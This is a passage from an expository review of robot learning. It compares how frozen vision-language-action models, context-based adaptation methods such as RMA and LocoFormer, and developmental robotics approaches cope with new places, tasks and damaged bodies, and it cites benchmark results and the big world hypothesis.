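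The 3.0% for moved objects is not directly comparable with NEO-VLA's 82.4% for changed layouts on LIBERO-Plus, because the layout category includes scenes in which the target stays put and extra objects appear around it. When Fei and colleagues separated the two changes, several earlier models lost little success with the extra objects and much more when the target moved. Success also depends on how far the object moves. Zhou and colleagues found that $\pi_0$ stopped succeeding once an object had moved by more than 0.2 simulator units, while $\pi_{0.5}$ kept some success up to about 0.4.

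These failures don't look like a shortage of concepts. If a bottle always stands in nearly the same place during training, a model can succeed by reaching for that place, which is another shortcut. After their broad training, the models learned the LIBERO tasks from a much narrower set of recordings, which probably undid part of the benefit. Developers could vary the bottle's position across recordings, but changed tasks are a harder problem. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but failed when one instruction asked for both. Recording every pair of known tasks would be tedious, and there would be far too many sequences of ten to record.

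### Failures that an average hides

A developer can't tell from a success rate what to repair. In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at GR00T N1.5, an earlier version of NVIDIA's robot model, on four long tasks in simulated kitchens, such as washing lettuce. They ran 20 episodes of each task under normal conditions, then repeated every episode under 12 altered conditions, for 1,040 runs in total. Each repeat kept the same kitchen, objects and random seed and changed only the lighting, the angle of the external camera, the position of the robot's base or the sharpness of the images.

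Turning the camera by up to six degrees and blurring the images slightly each lowered success by 18.8 percentage points, from 73.8% to 55.0%. With the turned camera, 4 of the 21 new failures came before the robot had completed the first step of its task, compared with 8 of 22 with the blur, but these numbers are too small to establish a difference between the two conditions. At the highest level of blur, all 59 runs that had succeeded under normal conditions failed before the first step was complete.

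A robot that makes no progress when its images are blurred may not be receiving the information it needs. In that case, neither retraining nor a new representation will help, and someone has to clean the lens. A robot that washes the lettuce and then fails has evidently recognised the lettuce. But Wang and colleagues point out that the first unfinished step isn't necessarily where the problem began.

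The paired runs also revealed changes that cancel out in an average. When the camera turned by no more than two degrees, four of the 80 episodes changed from success to failure and four from failure to success, so the success rate stayed the same. Since such a small turn can change the outcome, a developer can hardly list in advance every detail that might decide a run.

These results all come from one model, GR00T N1.5, on the easier tasks. Wang and colleagues started with 16 tasks and kept the four in which it succeeded at least 12 times out of 20 under normal conditions. They also tried two other models, but these had only one and two successes in 40 attempts, even under normal conditions.

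### Training in more homes

Real homes test broad training better than a simulator that repeats the same few scenes. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) put their wheeled, two-armed robots in three homes that were not in the training data and told them to tidy kitchens and bedrooms. Some tasks took two to five minutes, and the robots consistently made good progress in all three homes.

To test how the variety of homes affected performance, researchers trained versions of $\pi_{0.5}$ on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, keeping the number of distinct training samples the same. They tested each version in mock kitchens and bedrooms that none had seen. Performance generally rose with the number of locations, and the 104-location version did about as well as a control version trained on data from the test rooms themselves. On these tasks, a robot would have gained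 little from learning about its new home after it arrived.

This is the best evidence for the strategy of training broadly and then freezing the model, but it has limits. Although the test rooms were new, all four tasks occurred in the training data. The scores also measure progress rather than completed tasks, so a robot that picks up all four dishes and gets none of them into the sink earns half the points. In a separate test with types of object absent from the robot recordings, such as a funnel and safety goggles, performance also rose with more training locations, but more slowly than for familiar types. More locations weren't enough on their own, since performance was much worse without recordings from other robots and the rest of the training mixture, even for a version trained on the test rooms.

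How much further would more variety go? Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, found that a robot's performance in new places and with new objects improved roughly according to a power law,

$$Y = \beta X^{\alpha}.$$

Here $X$ is the number of training environments, objects, or environment-object pairs, and $Y$ can be read as the shortfall from a perfect score, so $\alpha$ is negative. Adding demonstrations in the same environments with the same objects produced no such pattern. For a task called Mouse Arrangement, they predicted that a score of 0.99 out of 1 would take 1,191 such pairs.

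A company could manage that, at least for one task. Under a power law, though, removing the last few failures takes far more data. If $\alpha$ were −0.5, to take a round number, cutting the shortfall to a tenth would take a hundred times as many pairs, so a score of 0.999 would take about 119,000. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some errors may remain however much data they add, but they had only six data points for each curve, too few to estimate that remainder, so they left it out of the formula.

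Results from simulated kitchens are less encouraging. In an experiment in *RoboCasa365* (2026), a model trained in 5 kitchens succeeded in 29.6% of attempts in kitchens it had not seen. The success rate was 39.6% with 25 training kitchens and 44.7% with 2,500. This last hundredfold increase removed about one failure in twelve. Most of the remaining failures presumably have causes other than unfamiliar kitchens, such as clumsy grasping, that training in more kitchens won't fix.

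### Robots at 124 sites

Most of these results come from the developers of the models or from simulators. In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with physical robots between 17 September and 28 October 2026. Paid operators took the robots to 124 sites, including offices, homes, parks, food courts and factories. At each site, operators made up tasks using the objects at hand, and two models attempted each task in turn. The operators did not know which model was which. The test included 5,699 such comparisons.

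The models included $\pi_{0.5}$ and recent VLA models such as GR00T N1.7, MolmoAct2 and LingBot-VLA v2. None had been trained for the particular task, and none succeeded in more than 13% of attempts in any of six categories, from picking up objects to using tools. The combined success rate was 30.7% on tasks that operators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty and 0.4% on those rated 9 or 10.

The tests also included three general-purpose AI models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Few systems have broader training, though little of it concerns moving a robot arm. In 901 direct comparisons with VLA models, the general-purpose models got further with the task 394 times, less far 265 times and equally far 242 times. A robot drawing on very broad knowledge can therefore do at least as well as one running a specialised model, but the 13% ceiling applied to the general-purpose models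 too.

The study isn't wholly independent, because at least five of its authors also helped develop MolmoAct2, which outperformed the other VLA models in every category. Concealing the models' identities from the operators reduces this concern, and a bias towards MolmoAct2 wouldn't explain why even that model failed so often.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained each VLA model on 100 demonstrations of each of 20 tasks and tested it 25 times per task. The best model succeeded in an average of 82.4% of trials on a low-cost arm, 84.0% on a research arm and 93.6% on a pair of arms. On a humanoid, no model completed any of the five tasks. These figures don't measure how much the demonstrations helped, because the tasks differed from those the operators had made up. The researchers also recorded the demonstrations at the test site with the same robot, so the test conditions were close to the training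 conditions.

Some failures remained after this training. When closing a laptop, MolmoAct2 got the lid nearly shut in 24 of 25 attempts but closed it completely in only seven. This could be state aliasing, in which the model can't distinguish a nearly closed lid from a closed one, or the model could simply stop pushing too soon. We can't tell which from the counts.

A frozen model can evidently do many more things when it is given a hundred demonstrations, but somebody has to provide them. At a minute each, a hundred demonstrations for each of 50 household tasks would take more than 80 hours of steering a robot by remote control, which few households would put up with. Li and colleagues showed that a single demonstration per task may be enough when one camera has moved.

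$\pi_{0.5}$ coped well with new homes when it knew the tasks, but new places remain a serious problem for some robots, as do new tasks. *LocoManiLab* (2026) compared 12 models for humanoid robots that walk and handle objects. The best model on new tasks scored 25.2% on them, compared with 80.2% on tasks it had practised, and no model averaged more than 15.5% in new scenes. Success in new places seems to depend heavily on the robot and on what its training covered.

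### The big world hypothesis

Developers can answer each of these results by promising more data. Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed think this will never be enough. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes their 2024 statement of the big world hypothesis, which says that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". They expect the agent to remain much smaller however fast computers improve, because the world becomes more complex too. That is plausible for a stock market full of trading programs, but less convincing for a household task like washing dishes, because a sink of dirty dishes is about as complex as it was in 1990.

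Sutton argued in a 2026 interview for Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that the world must be far more complex than any one agent because it contains many other agents. An agent therefore has to rely on rough approximations. The best approximation depends on where the agent is, so it should keep learning one that is "tuned to the part of the world we're in". In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) further conclude that a small agent has to choose what to take in, keep and discard.

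The interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation, apparently with success. Javed replied that engineers must have built the simulator, noticed where it differed from real roads and corrected it, probably several times. If the agent learned its own model of the world, it could make those corrections itself. Sutton added that no simulator captures such things as friction and wear in the motors of a particular robot. (Both have a commercial interest in the question, having founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning.)

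A robot can cope with worn motors by retuning. Javed's reply goes further towards self-direction because it would remove the engineers from the process. But the argument is about cost, which may be acceptable for cars that all share the same software.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) appear to prove more with a mathematical version of the hypothesis in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They treat the agent as part of the world it acts in. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent in this world would be a finite pattern of cells, so the world would always be larger than the agent, however large the agent grew. Lewandowski and colleagues show that any such agent has limited capacity, and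 that in their setting an agent that stops learning does worse than it could.

The second result depends on what they count as doing well. Their measure, interactivity, rewards behaviour that is complex but that the agent can learn to predict. In their experiments they calculate it as

$$\text{interactivity} = E_{stopped} - E_{learning},$$

where $E_{learning}$ is the agent's prediction error while it keeps learning and $E_{stopped}$ is the error of a copy that has stopped. For an agent that has itself stopped, the two are equal and the score is zero. This makes sense as a way to study continual learning, but it can't show that a frozen robot will fold towels badly, because folding towels well earns nothing on this measure.

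### What a robot's tasks require

The usual reply to the big world hypothesis is that a robot needs to represent only as much of the world as its tasks require. A robot that loads dishwashers can ignore the stock market, the weather and the titles of the books on the shelf. It needs only the distinctions that affect its choice of action, and these can be few even if the world is very large.

Whether a frozen model can hold all the distinctions robots need depends on how much those distinctions vary from home to home. Suppose a robot in any home needs 50 distinctions that all homes share and 5 that are unique to that home. A robot that learns in its own home needs 55, while a frozen model for 1,000 homes needs $50 + 5 \times 1{,}000 = 5{,}050$, which a network with billions of weights should hold easily. If each home instead had millions of unique distinctions that mattered, the frozen model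 would run out of room, and a robot that formed new representations in its own home would have a real advantage.

The failures reported so far don't seem to come from limited model capacity. NEO-VLA has two billion weights in its main network alone, and a few numbers are enough to describe a bottle's position on a table. Better training data would probably correct failures involving the bottle's position without a larger model. The results therefore neither confirm nor refute the big world hypothesis, which is about the failures that would remain after developers had used their data as well as they could.

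The opposite conjecture, the Platonic representation hypothesis, is that models trained on enough varied data converge on the same description of reality. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* infers from this that an agent trained in a sufficiently broad range of simulated worlds should be able to work in the real one without further training. The near tie between $\pi_{0.5}$ and its control version in the mock homes is what one would expect if this were true of tidying up, but the results from the 2,500 simulated kitchens are harder to reconcile with it.

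Even a model with unlimited capacity can't store what nobody has recorded. If the 1,001st home has a cupboard that opens in a way none of the others did, a larger network won't help, because nobody foresaw that cupboard. The reply about tasks therefore works best when somebody can say what the tasks are. A canteen operator can describe nearly everything a dishwasher-loading robot will have to do, but the owner of a household robot may ask for something new at any time, and frozen models still do badly on new tasks.

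## Adapting to change without forming new representations

A robot with frozen weights can still adapt. Most VLA models act only on current readings from their cameras and joint sensors, but a robot can also track the results of its recent movements. If its arm keeps ending up lower than commanded, it is probably holding something heavy, and it can apply more force using variables it already has.

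Each unexpected change that a robot can handle by re-estimating quantities it already represents weakens the case for forming new representations. Engineers have built robots that adapt this way for at least twenty years, so there is a fair amount of evidence about which changes they can handle.

### Re-measuring a damaged body

In 2006, researchers at Cornell University described a four-legged robot, with eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors, that worked out the shape of its own body. The robot began with a random movement and recorded how its body tilted. A search program then produced 15 candidate models of the body, each a simulated arrangement of limbs that might explain the recording. The program chose the movement whose outcome the models disagreed about most, because testing it would best show which models were wrong, and the robot carried it out. After 16 such cycles, the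 program used the most accurate model to find a way of walking in simulation.

When the robot lost the lower part of one leg, it repeated the process, starting from its best model so far. It worked out that the leg had become shorter and found a new gait that kept it moving forward.

At the start, the program could model eight limbs joined in any flat arrangement. After the damage, it kept the arrangement it had found and could change only the sizes of the limbs. A shorter leg is a new value of an old variable, so the program was retuning an existing model. A jammed motor would be harder to represent, since the program could describe it only as an odd set of limb lengths. The models also predicted friction poorly, which was probably one reason the real gait differed from the simulated one.

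In 30 runs of each method, with the same number of movements, the robot found the correct arrangement of limbs notably more often when it chose informative movements itself than when it moved at random. Self-direction can therefore be useful even to a robot whose designers have supplied all the variables.

### Searching a prepared set of gaits

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes a method that needs no diagnosis. The robot had six legs and 18 motors, and 36 numbers defined each gait. The designers summarised a gait by the share of time each leg spends on the ground. With five possible levels per leg, there are $5^6 = 15{,}625$ combinations. Before the robot went into use, a program simulated millions of gaits and stored the best one it found for each of about 13,000 combinations, along with its predicted speed.

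When the robot detects that it has slowed down, it tries a promising gait from this collection and measures its speed with a depth camera. It then revises the predicted speeds of that gait and similar ones. If a gait that relies heavily on the middle left leg fails, the robot also lowers its predictions for other gaits that use that leg. The search ends when a gait reaches more than 90% of the highest speed the robot still predicts for any gait. The table gives median speeds in metres per second.

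| Condition | Standard hand-designed gait | Gait found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

When the robot had a shortened, unpowered or missing leg, or two missing legs, its search took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials. The search changed only the predicted speeds. The gaits, the six numbers describing them and the measure of success stayed the same, and the robot never represented the fact that a leg was missing.

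The fixed description was the main reason the search was so fast. When Cully and colleagues applied a standard search directly to the 36 numbers, it found no working gait. The designers didn't have to choose the description very carefully, since six descriptors picked at random from 63 gave similar results. A representation settled in advance helped this robot deal with damage that nobody had planned for.

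The collection must contain something that still works. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) describes this assumption in a closely related method and says it holds mainly for complex machines such as humanoids and many-legged robots. A cart that loses one of its two driven wheels has far fewer options. The robot must also be able to withstand several bad trials, which is reasonable to expect on a laboratory floor but not on a staircase.

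### Inferring load and terrain from half a second of movement

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, wanted a four-legged robot to adapt before it fell over. In simulation, where the true conditions are known, they described them with 17 numbers $e$: the mass and position of the load, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction and the height of the ground. One network compressed these into eight numbers, $z = \mu(e)$, and another learned to walk given $z$ and the robot's current state. A real robot can't look up $e$, so a third network learned to estimate $z$ from the last 50 states $x$ and commands $a$, which cover half a second:

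$$\hat z_t = \phi(x_{t-50:t-1},\, a_{t-50:t-1}).$$

On the real robot, the weights of the networks are frozen. Only the eight numbers change, about ten times a second.

In simulation, the robot succeeded in 73.5% of runs with these estimates and 52.1% without them. Knowing the true conditions would have raised the success rate only to 76.2%. A version that estimated the physical quantities themselves succeeded in only 56.5% of runs. Kumar and colleagues point out that some quantities affect movement in the same way, so the robot's recent movements can't separate them. The eight numbers only have to specify the right correction, so if mud and a heavy load both require stronger steps, the same numbers can describe both.

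The robot also coped with conditions outside its training. It had trained with loads of up to 6 kg, but it carried up to 12 kg, which is its own weight, with a high success rate. It walked down the steps of a hiking trail in 70% of trials and crossed a foam mattress in all five trials, although its training in simulation had included neither stairs nor soft ground. On an oily sheet, two of the eight numbers shifted when the robot began to slip and stayed shifted while the ground remained slippery.

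A robot can evidently cope with a factor nobody listed, as long as it disturbs movement in much the same way as a listed one. Kumar and colleagues claim no more than this, and say that the training conditions should cover what the robot will encounter. Their robot was also blind, so it could respond to a drop only after its foot had missed the ground, and it sometimes couldn't handle sudden falls on the way downstairs.

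*RoboAda* (2026) brings similar corrections to robot arms. It leaves a frozen model unchanged and replaces the model's commands with ones suited to the robot's current body, using only the planned movement and readings from the robot's joints. In simulation, it improved five frozen models under every physical change in the test. This can help a weakened arm reach the place the model has selected, but it doesn't correct a wrong selection, such as the place where the salad dressing used to be.

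### A frozen network with a long memory

In the current form of this idea, a single network computes the next action directly from a long record of the robot's recent inputs and actions, called the context, without making a separate estimate. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained such a network in simulation on about 100,000 computer-generated robots with two or four legs, some of them on wheels. The input doesn't describe the body, so the network has to infer what it needs from how the body responds. The record is kept after a fall, so the network can use information from a failed attempt in the next one.

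The network processes the record in segments of 128 steps. Each of its six layers can draw on the previous segment, so the network can use information from up to $(6+1) \times 128 = 896$ steps ago, or about 18 seconds at 50 steps per second.

Liu and colleagues tested it in simulation on ten commercial and research robots that were not in the training set, scoring each from 0 to 1 on how far it got towards a goal. The average was 0.96, rising to 0.98 after five seconds of practice. Networks trained on each robot separately averaged 0.99. A network that was given the robot's measurements but had only a short memory averaged 0.78, mostly because it did badly on a few robots.

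The tests on damaged robots are more striking. With one knee locked, a four-legged robot tipped forwards at first but was walking on its other three within two or three seconds. Another walked on stilts that made its legs far longer than any in training. A third, with its lower legs cut off, stepped in place for a while before it began to move along with large swings of the thigh. A robot balancing on two legs without ankles fell on its first attempt and walked steadily on its third.

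Liu and colleagues give no success rates for these demonstrations, so it is hard to know how typical they are. It is also unclear how much the changes differed from what was covered in training. Training varied the joints' range of movement widely, and a locked knee is roughly a joint with no range. Training also varied leg length, and stilts are an extreme case of that. The researchers designed the whole space of training robots by hand, which they list as a limitation.

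When designers know what is likely to change, letting the network work everything out for itself may not be the best approach. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) compared a network of this general kind with two that first estimate a description of the body, either as physical measurements or in a compressed form. Robots using either of these two usually walked better when their bodies were altered, and the networks produced their estimates within half a second. This result differs from what Kumar and colleagues found for physical quantities, so the advantage presumably depends on which quantities the robot has to estimate.

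### Hands, ropes and unfamiliar tasks

Manipulation is harder for these methods because the robot has to adapt to objects as well as to its own body. Results for robot hands were mixed. *DexFormer* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a network in simulation on 300 variants of three hands, then tested it on the three standard hands and on new variants. The network successfully grasped and moved objects in 77.5% of attempts on average, compared with 73.0% for a version without history. On the standard hands, using history raised the success rate from 56.5% to 74.2% for one, barely changed it for another, and lowered it from 77.6% to 71.7% for the third.

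Zhang and colleagues also locked one finger joint at a time. Performance fell slightly when the locked joint was near a fingertip and much more when it was at the base of a finger or the thumb. The robots did better when given four seconds instead of two. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as partial compensation for the damage, though the extra time could also help without any adaptation.

*RopeFormer* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test of memory. It applied LocoFormer's method to swinging, twirling and whipping ropes, which respond very differently to the same movement depending on their weight and stiffness. The same frozen network was run on 384 simulated ropes, with its memory either kept or wiped between attempts. When the robot could observe only the tip of the rope, it succeeded on 79.8% of later attempts at the swinging task with memory and 48.2% without. When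 it could observe six points along the rope, the figures were 77.7% and 74.7%, so memory mainly made up for what the robot couldn't see.

With unfamiliar ropes, a real humanoid struck an average of 0.2 out of three balls with the whip on its first attempt and 2.3 on its third. But in the simulated twirling task with one visible point, keeping the memory slowed the robot by about a fifth of a second on the stiffest ropes. A long record can also mislead a network. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model given its own recent actions can end up copying the last one. To prevent this, its developers vary which parts of the record the model receives in training.

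None of these robots had to learn a new task, which is what frozen VLA models did worst at. Including a demonstration in the context can help considerably. In *RoboICL* (2026), the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot arm on three tasks. Its average progress score rose from 14.45 with no demonstrations to 78.89 with three, without any change to its weights. *RoboTTT* (2026) extended a robot's context to about 8,000 time steps, and its model copied a task from a single video of a person in 6 out of 10 trials. The comparison models failed every trial.

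The largest reported gain is in *Introducing S1*, published in August 2026 by Skild AI, the company behind LocoFormer. Skild AI trained two versions of a model on the same 100,000 hours of data and tested them on tasks not in that data. The version given one video of the task completed 66% of steps, compared with 9% for the version given a verbal instruction. Among other things, the robots potted a plant and flipped a pancake. For the plant, the robot started moving 11 minutes after recording began.

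These success rates are per step and come from the company's own tests, in which a person stepped in after failures so that the robot could attempt the remaining steps. If a task had ten steps and each succeeded independently 66% of the time, the robot would complete all ten unaided in under 2% of attempts. Training the language version on 2,000 demonstrations of the new tasks raised its per-step rate to 86%, at which the robot would complete all ten unaided in about 22% of attempts.

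Even so, the result weakens the argument that a robot needs new weights for each new task. It does less to weaken the claim that someone has to supply what is new, because a person recorded the video. The model also did noticeably worse when the objects' positions differed so much from those in the video that it had to use the opposite arm for half of its actions.

### Whether activations can hold something new

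A network's activations are the numbers it computes on the way from input to output, and they change with every input even if the weights are frozen. In LocoFormer, the activations for four humanoid bodies were similar during the first second of walking but had separated into four clusters after five seconds, even though the network had no labels for the bodies. This looks like a new representation, if the test is whether a robot can distinguish situations that it previously represented identically.

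But the network could have produced all four descriptions on the day its developers froze it. Write the contents of its memory as $m_t$ and its weights as $\theta$. Each new input $x_{t+1}$ updates the memory by a fixed rule,

$$m_{t+1} = F_\theta(m_t, x_{t+1}).$$

The evidence about the body changed during the five seconds, but the rule for interpreting it stayed the same. Suppose the cleaning robot has a memory of this kind and feels a curtain give way. It can treat the curtain differently from then on only if $F_\theta$ preserves the difference between objects that yield and objects that don't. Training may have discarded that difference if nothing in the simulator ever yielded to a push.

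Those who think frozen networks can represent something new argue that a network can combine familiar features in ways that did not appear in its training. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) tested this with simple linear functions. Networks trained on a narrow part of the range learned a specialised solution, but with enough variety in training, they switched to one that worked across the whole range. *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) found that networks trained on one combination of basic functions could handle other combinations of the same functions from examples. Networks trained only on the separate functions did this poorly. Developers may therefore have to include examples of combining in training, as well as variety.

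In *ICLR*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) offer more direct evidence from language models. They placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a grid and gave a frozen model a long list in which each word was a grid neighbour of the one before. Once the model had enough of the list in its context, its activations for these words took on the shape of the grid, and it began to predict valid neighbours. Copying pairs from earlier in the list couldn't account for its accuracy. Nobody had trained the model on this grid, and the words' usual meanings were unrelated to it. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week in a scrambled order, the new order appeared in the activations, but the usual one remained more prominent.

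A frozen network acquired the grid's structure from experience, but it may not be able to use that structure for anything else. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave models a similar list, followed by examples of a rule such as "name the word two places further down". Freely available models got at most about 40% right on a four-by-four grid, although their activations reflected its layout. Lepori and colleagues call such representations largely "inert". Several models did much better when the prompt spelled out each word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle.

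They also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which reason in words before they answer. Both models did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Much stronger models have replaced both, so this result may be out of date. It is still useful for setting a requirement for robots. A robot that has learned to expect a curtain to yield to the next push should also be able to plan a route through it, and predicting the push correctly doesn't prove that it can.

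The robot experiments don't settle the dispute, because they mostly change the value of something that already varied in training, such as load or leg length, or require a new sequence of movements. A better test would hold some factor constant throughout training, for example by making every surface rigid, and then vary it. If the frozen network learned from a few pushes that some surfaces yield, and used this in a task unrelated to pushing, the case that it can form new representations would be much stronger.

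Supporters of developmental robotics can't object to frozen weights as such, because their developmental program is fixed too. In a frozen network with a memory, the weights correspond to that program and the memory is the part that develops. The practical difference is how much the memory holds and how long it lasts. LocoFormer's memory covers at most the last 18 seconds, so a robot that learned to walk on its stumps in the morning would have to learn to do so again in the afternoon.

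## How robots can form new representations through their own activity

A robot that has to relearn its gait every afternoon needs a more lasting way to store what it learns. Developmental roboticists have built robots and simulated robots that permanently store new categories, features and actions. In many of their experiments, however, a person chose what the robot experienced, so the results are better evidence that robots can form new representations than that they can direct their own development.

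### Growing categories from experience

Weng and Zhang tested their ideas at Michigan State University on SAIL, a human-sized robot on wheels with one arm, two cameras and a microphone. Its developmental program stored experience in a tree. Each entry paired what the robot had sensed with what it had done, such as a picture of a corridor and the direction it then took. At the top of the tree, the program used both the pictures and the directions to sort these pairs into a few coarse groups, then calculated which combinations of pixels best separated the groups. It repeated this for finer groups on the lower branches.

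Suppose the robot had turned left at the same corner once in sunshine and once at dusk. Brightness would not help separate left turns from right turns, so the tree would ignore it, but it might use the position of a door frame. Nobody had to specify which features to use. The search for the best match also stayed fast as the tree grew, and SAIL could update its direction about ten times a second on a computer with 512 megabytes of memory.

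A teacher trained SAIL to drive along the corridors of the engineering building by pushing on its body, which moved the wheels in proportion to the force. After four trips, the teacher began to push only where the robot needed help. After about ten, SAIL could follow the corridors using only its cameras. It learned spoken commands in a similar way. A trainer said the command and then pressed a sensor that triggered the right movement. After 15 to 30 minutes, SAIL responded correctly to about 90% of commands. The trainer gave each arm and eye command only ten times, so some of the best and worst results differ by two attempts.

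SAIL could also combine movements it already knew. The trainer gave a new command $C$, followed by two familiar commands $c_1$ and $c_2$, which produced the movements $a_1$ and $a_2$. Later, $C$ alone was enough:

$$C \to c_1 \to a_1 \to c_2 \to a_2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad C \to a_1 \to a_2.$$

Because $c_1$ and $c_2$ are missing the second time, the program stored what had usually followed each situation and passed these expectations back to earlier situations. This gave SAIL an action that was not on its original list, whereas the can-collecting robot could never gain a new action by adjusting $\beta$.

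These experiments support the claim that a robot can form new representations while in use. They provide much less evidence of self-direction, because SAIL's features helped it make distinctions that its teachers had chosen. It grouped two pictures of a corridor separately largely because somebody had pushed the robot in different directions. Weng and Zhang describe developmental programming as the only approach that works in uncontrolled real-world environments, but they did not test a robot with fixed representations in the same corridors for comparison. One of their earlier robots had found its way around the engineering building by camera, using a similar tree that could not grow step by step, so building the tree beforehand may have been enough for corridors.

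A program that keeps adding categories also has to avoid making one out of every odd reading. Blank, Kumar and colleagues (2005), in *Bringing up robot*, used a vector quantizer, which represents each group of similar readings by one typical example. The quantizer averages the most recent readings and adds a new example only when they differ from every stored example and continue to differ for a while. A single stray echo therefore doesn't create a category, but a doorway that takes the robot several steps to pass can.

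They tested this on a simulated wheeled robot that had to follow the wall around two connected rooms. A program written for the task supplied the correct movements, and a neural network learned to imitate them. The quantizer selected the training examples by keeping only the readings where the category changed, so that long stretches of straight wall didn't make the network forget how to handle corners. Eight of the ten networks trained this way followed the wall without getting stuck. Of ten trained on the unfiltered readings, only two avoided getting stuck against a wall, and those kept circling in one of the rooms.

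The quantizer created 87 categories on average for these two small rooms. Blank and colleagues take this as a sign that people's intuitions are a poor guide to how a robot should describe its world. That seems too strong, since they also found the number depends heavily on the quantizer's settings. Besides, the network worked from the raw distance readings, not the categories, which only determined what it practised.

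In a second experiment, the network used only categories formed from the robot's own experience. The simulated robot wandered around a room with coloured walls for 5,000 steps and recorded what it sensed. Two self-organizing maps, which are grids whose cells come to stand for similar inputs, then reduced each camera image of 900 numbers and each set of 16 distance readings to a position on a grid. From ten hand-driven demonstrations per goal, the network learned to reach either of two places, given only the grid positions for its current location and the goal. It still succeeded when the robot started at a different angle and its sensors were noisy. But a person picked both goals, and all the learning took place offline between the wandering and the test, so the robot's description of the room stayed fixed while it was in use.

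### Starting from sensors without labels

In *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors*, Pierce and Kuipers (1997) gave a learning program 29 numbers from a simulated robot's sensors and let it send two numbers to the motors, without telling it what any of them meant. Twenty-four of the sensors measured distance in different directions, although one of these was broken and always returned 0.2. Another sensor measured the battery's voltage, and the last four made up a compass.

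The program began by driving at random and calculating how similarly each pair of sensors behaved. One of its two measures is the average gap between the readings of sensors $i$ and $j$ up to time $t$:

$$d_{ij} = \frac{1}{t+1}\sum_{\tau=0}^{t} |x_i(\tau)-x_j(\tau)|.$$

Suppose one distance sensor reads 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 in turn.

| Compared with | Readings | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| The distance sensor next to it | 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.07 |
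| The broken distance sensor | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.33 |
| The battery sensor | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.47 |

Neighbouring distance sensors usually face the same wall, so the difference between their readings is small. Two distance sensors on opposite sides of the robot will often give different readings, so the program needs a second measure, which compares how often each sensor returns each value. Over a long drive, both sensors will have registered a similar mixture of near and far. The program used these two measures to find groups of related sensors and then worked out how they were arranged on the robot's body.

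The program also analysed the motors, replacing the raw signals with one control for each way the robot could move. A robot with two treads, for example, would get controls for driving and turning instead of one for each tread. The program then generated candidate features from the sensor readings and tried to control them. It kept the features it could control, and learned to bring each one to a chosen value and to travel while holding one steady. A robot that keeps its distance reading on one side constant as it travels is following a wall, even if it has no built-in knowledge of walls. The program had reduced a continuous room to a limited set of views and actions, much like the table that a designer wrote for the can-collecting robot.

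This result suggests that engineers don't have to choose a robot's variables, but the simulated world was very forgiving. The sensors had no noise, nothing moved except the robot, and it stopped as soon as its motors did. Pierce and Kuipers call their result an existence proof. *Learning from Uninterpreted Experience in the SSH*, by Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues, later described it as the solution to "a very restricted version of this problem" and set out to work with physical robots. Provost, Kuipers and Miikkulainen (2005) used a related method, in which a robot learned perceptual features while it explored and then built longer actions that carried it from one distinctive state to another.

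Pierce and Kuipers also built a good deal of statistics and control theory into their program, which is consistent with Sloman and Chappell's view that powerful learners need a lot built in. Pierce and Kuipers suggest using the program, for example, to let a newly designed robot learn the properties of its own sensors and motors. A manufacturer could run this learning process once, before delivery, and freeze the result.

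### Choosing what to practise

Random driving is a reasonable way for a robot to explore a 6 by 4 metre room, but in a larger world the robot could spend most of its time learning nothing. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, proposed that a robot should prefer whatever it is getting better at predicting. This is a form of intrinsic motivation in which the robot is rewarded for learning.

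The robot stores each experience as a set of sensor readings, an action and an outcome. At first all experiences belong to one region. When a region contains too many, the program splits it in two at some value of one variable, choosing the split that makes the outcomes within each half as uniform as possible. Every region has its own predictor and its own record of errors. The learning progress in a region is the fall in its average error:

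$$LP = \bar e_{earlier} - \bar e_{recent}.$$

Each average typically covers about 25 errors, and the earlier one lies 15 errors further back. To choose an action, the robot lists some candidates, finds the region each belongs to and usually picks the candidate whose region has the highest learning progress. It sometimes acts at random, so it can also explore neglected regions.

Suppose a robot can look at a blank wall, watch static on a television or push a ball.

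| Activity | Earlier error | Recent error | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Watching static | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pushing the ball | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

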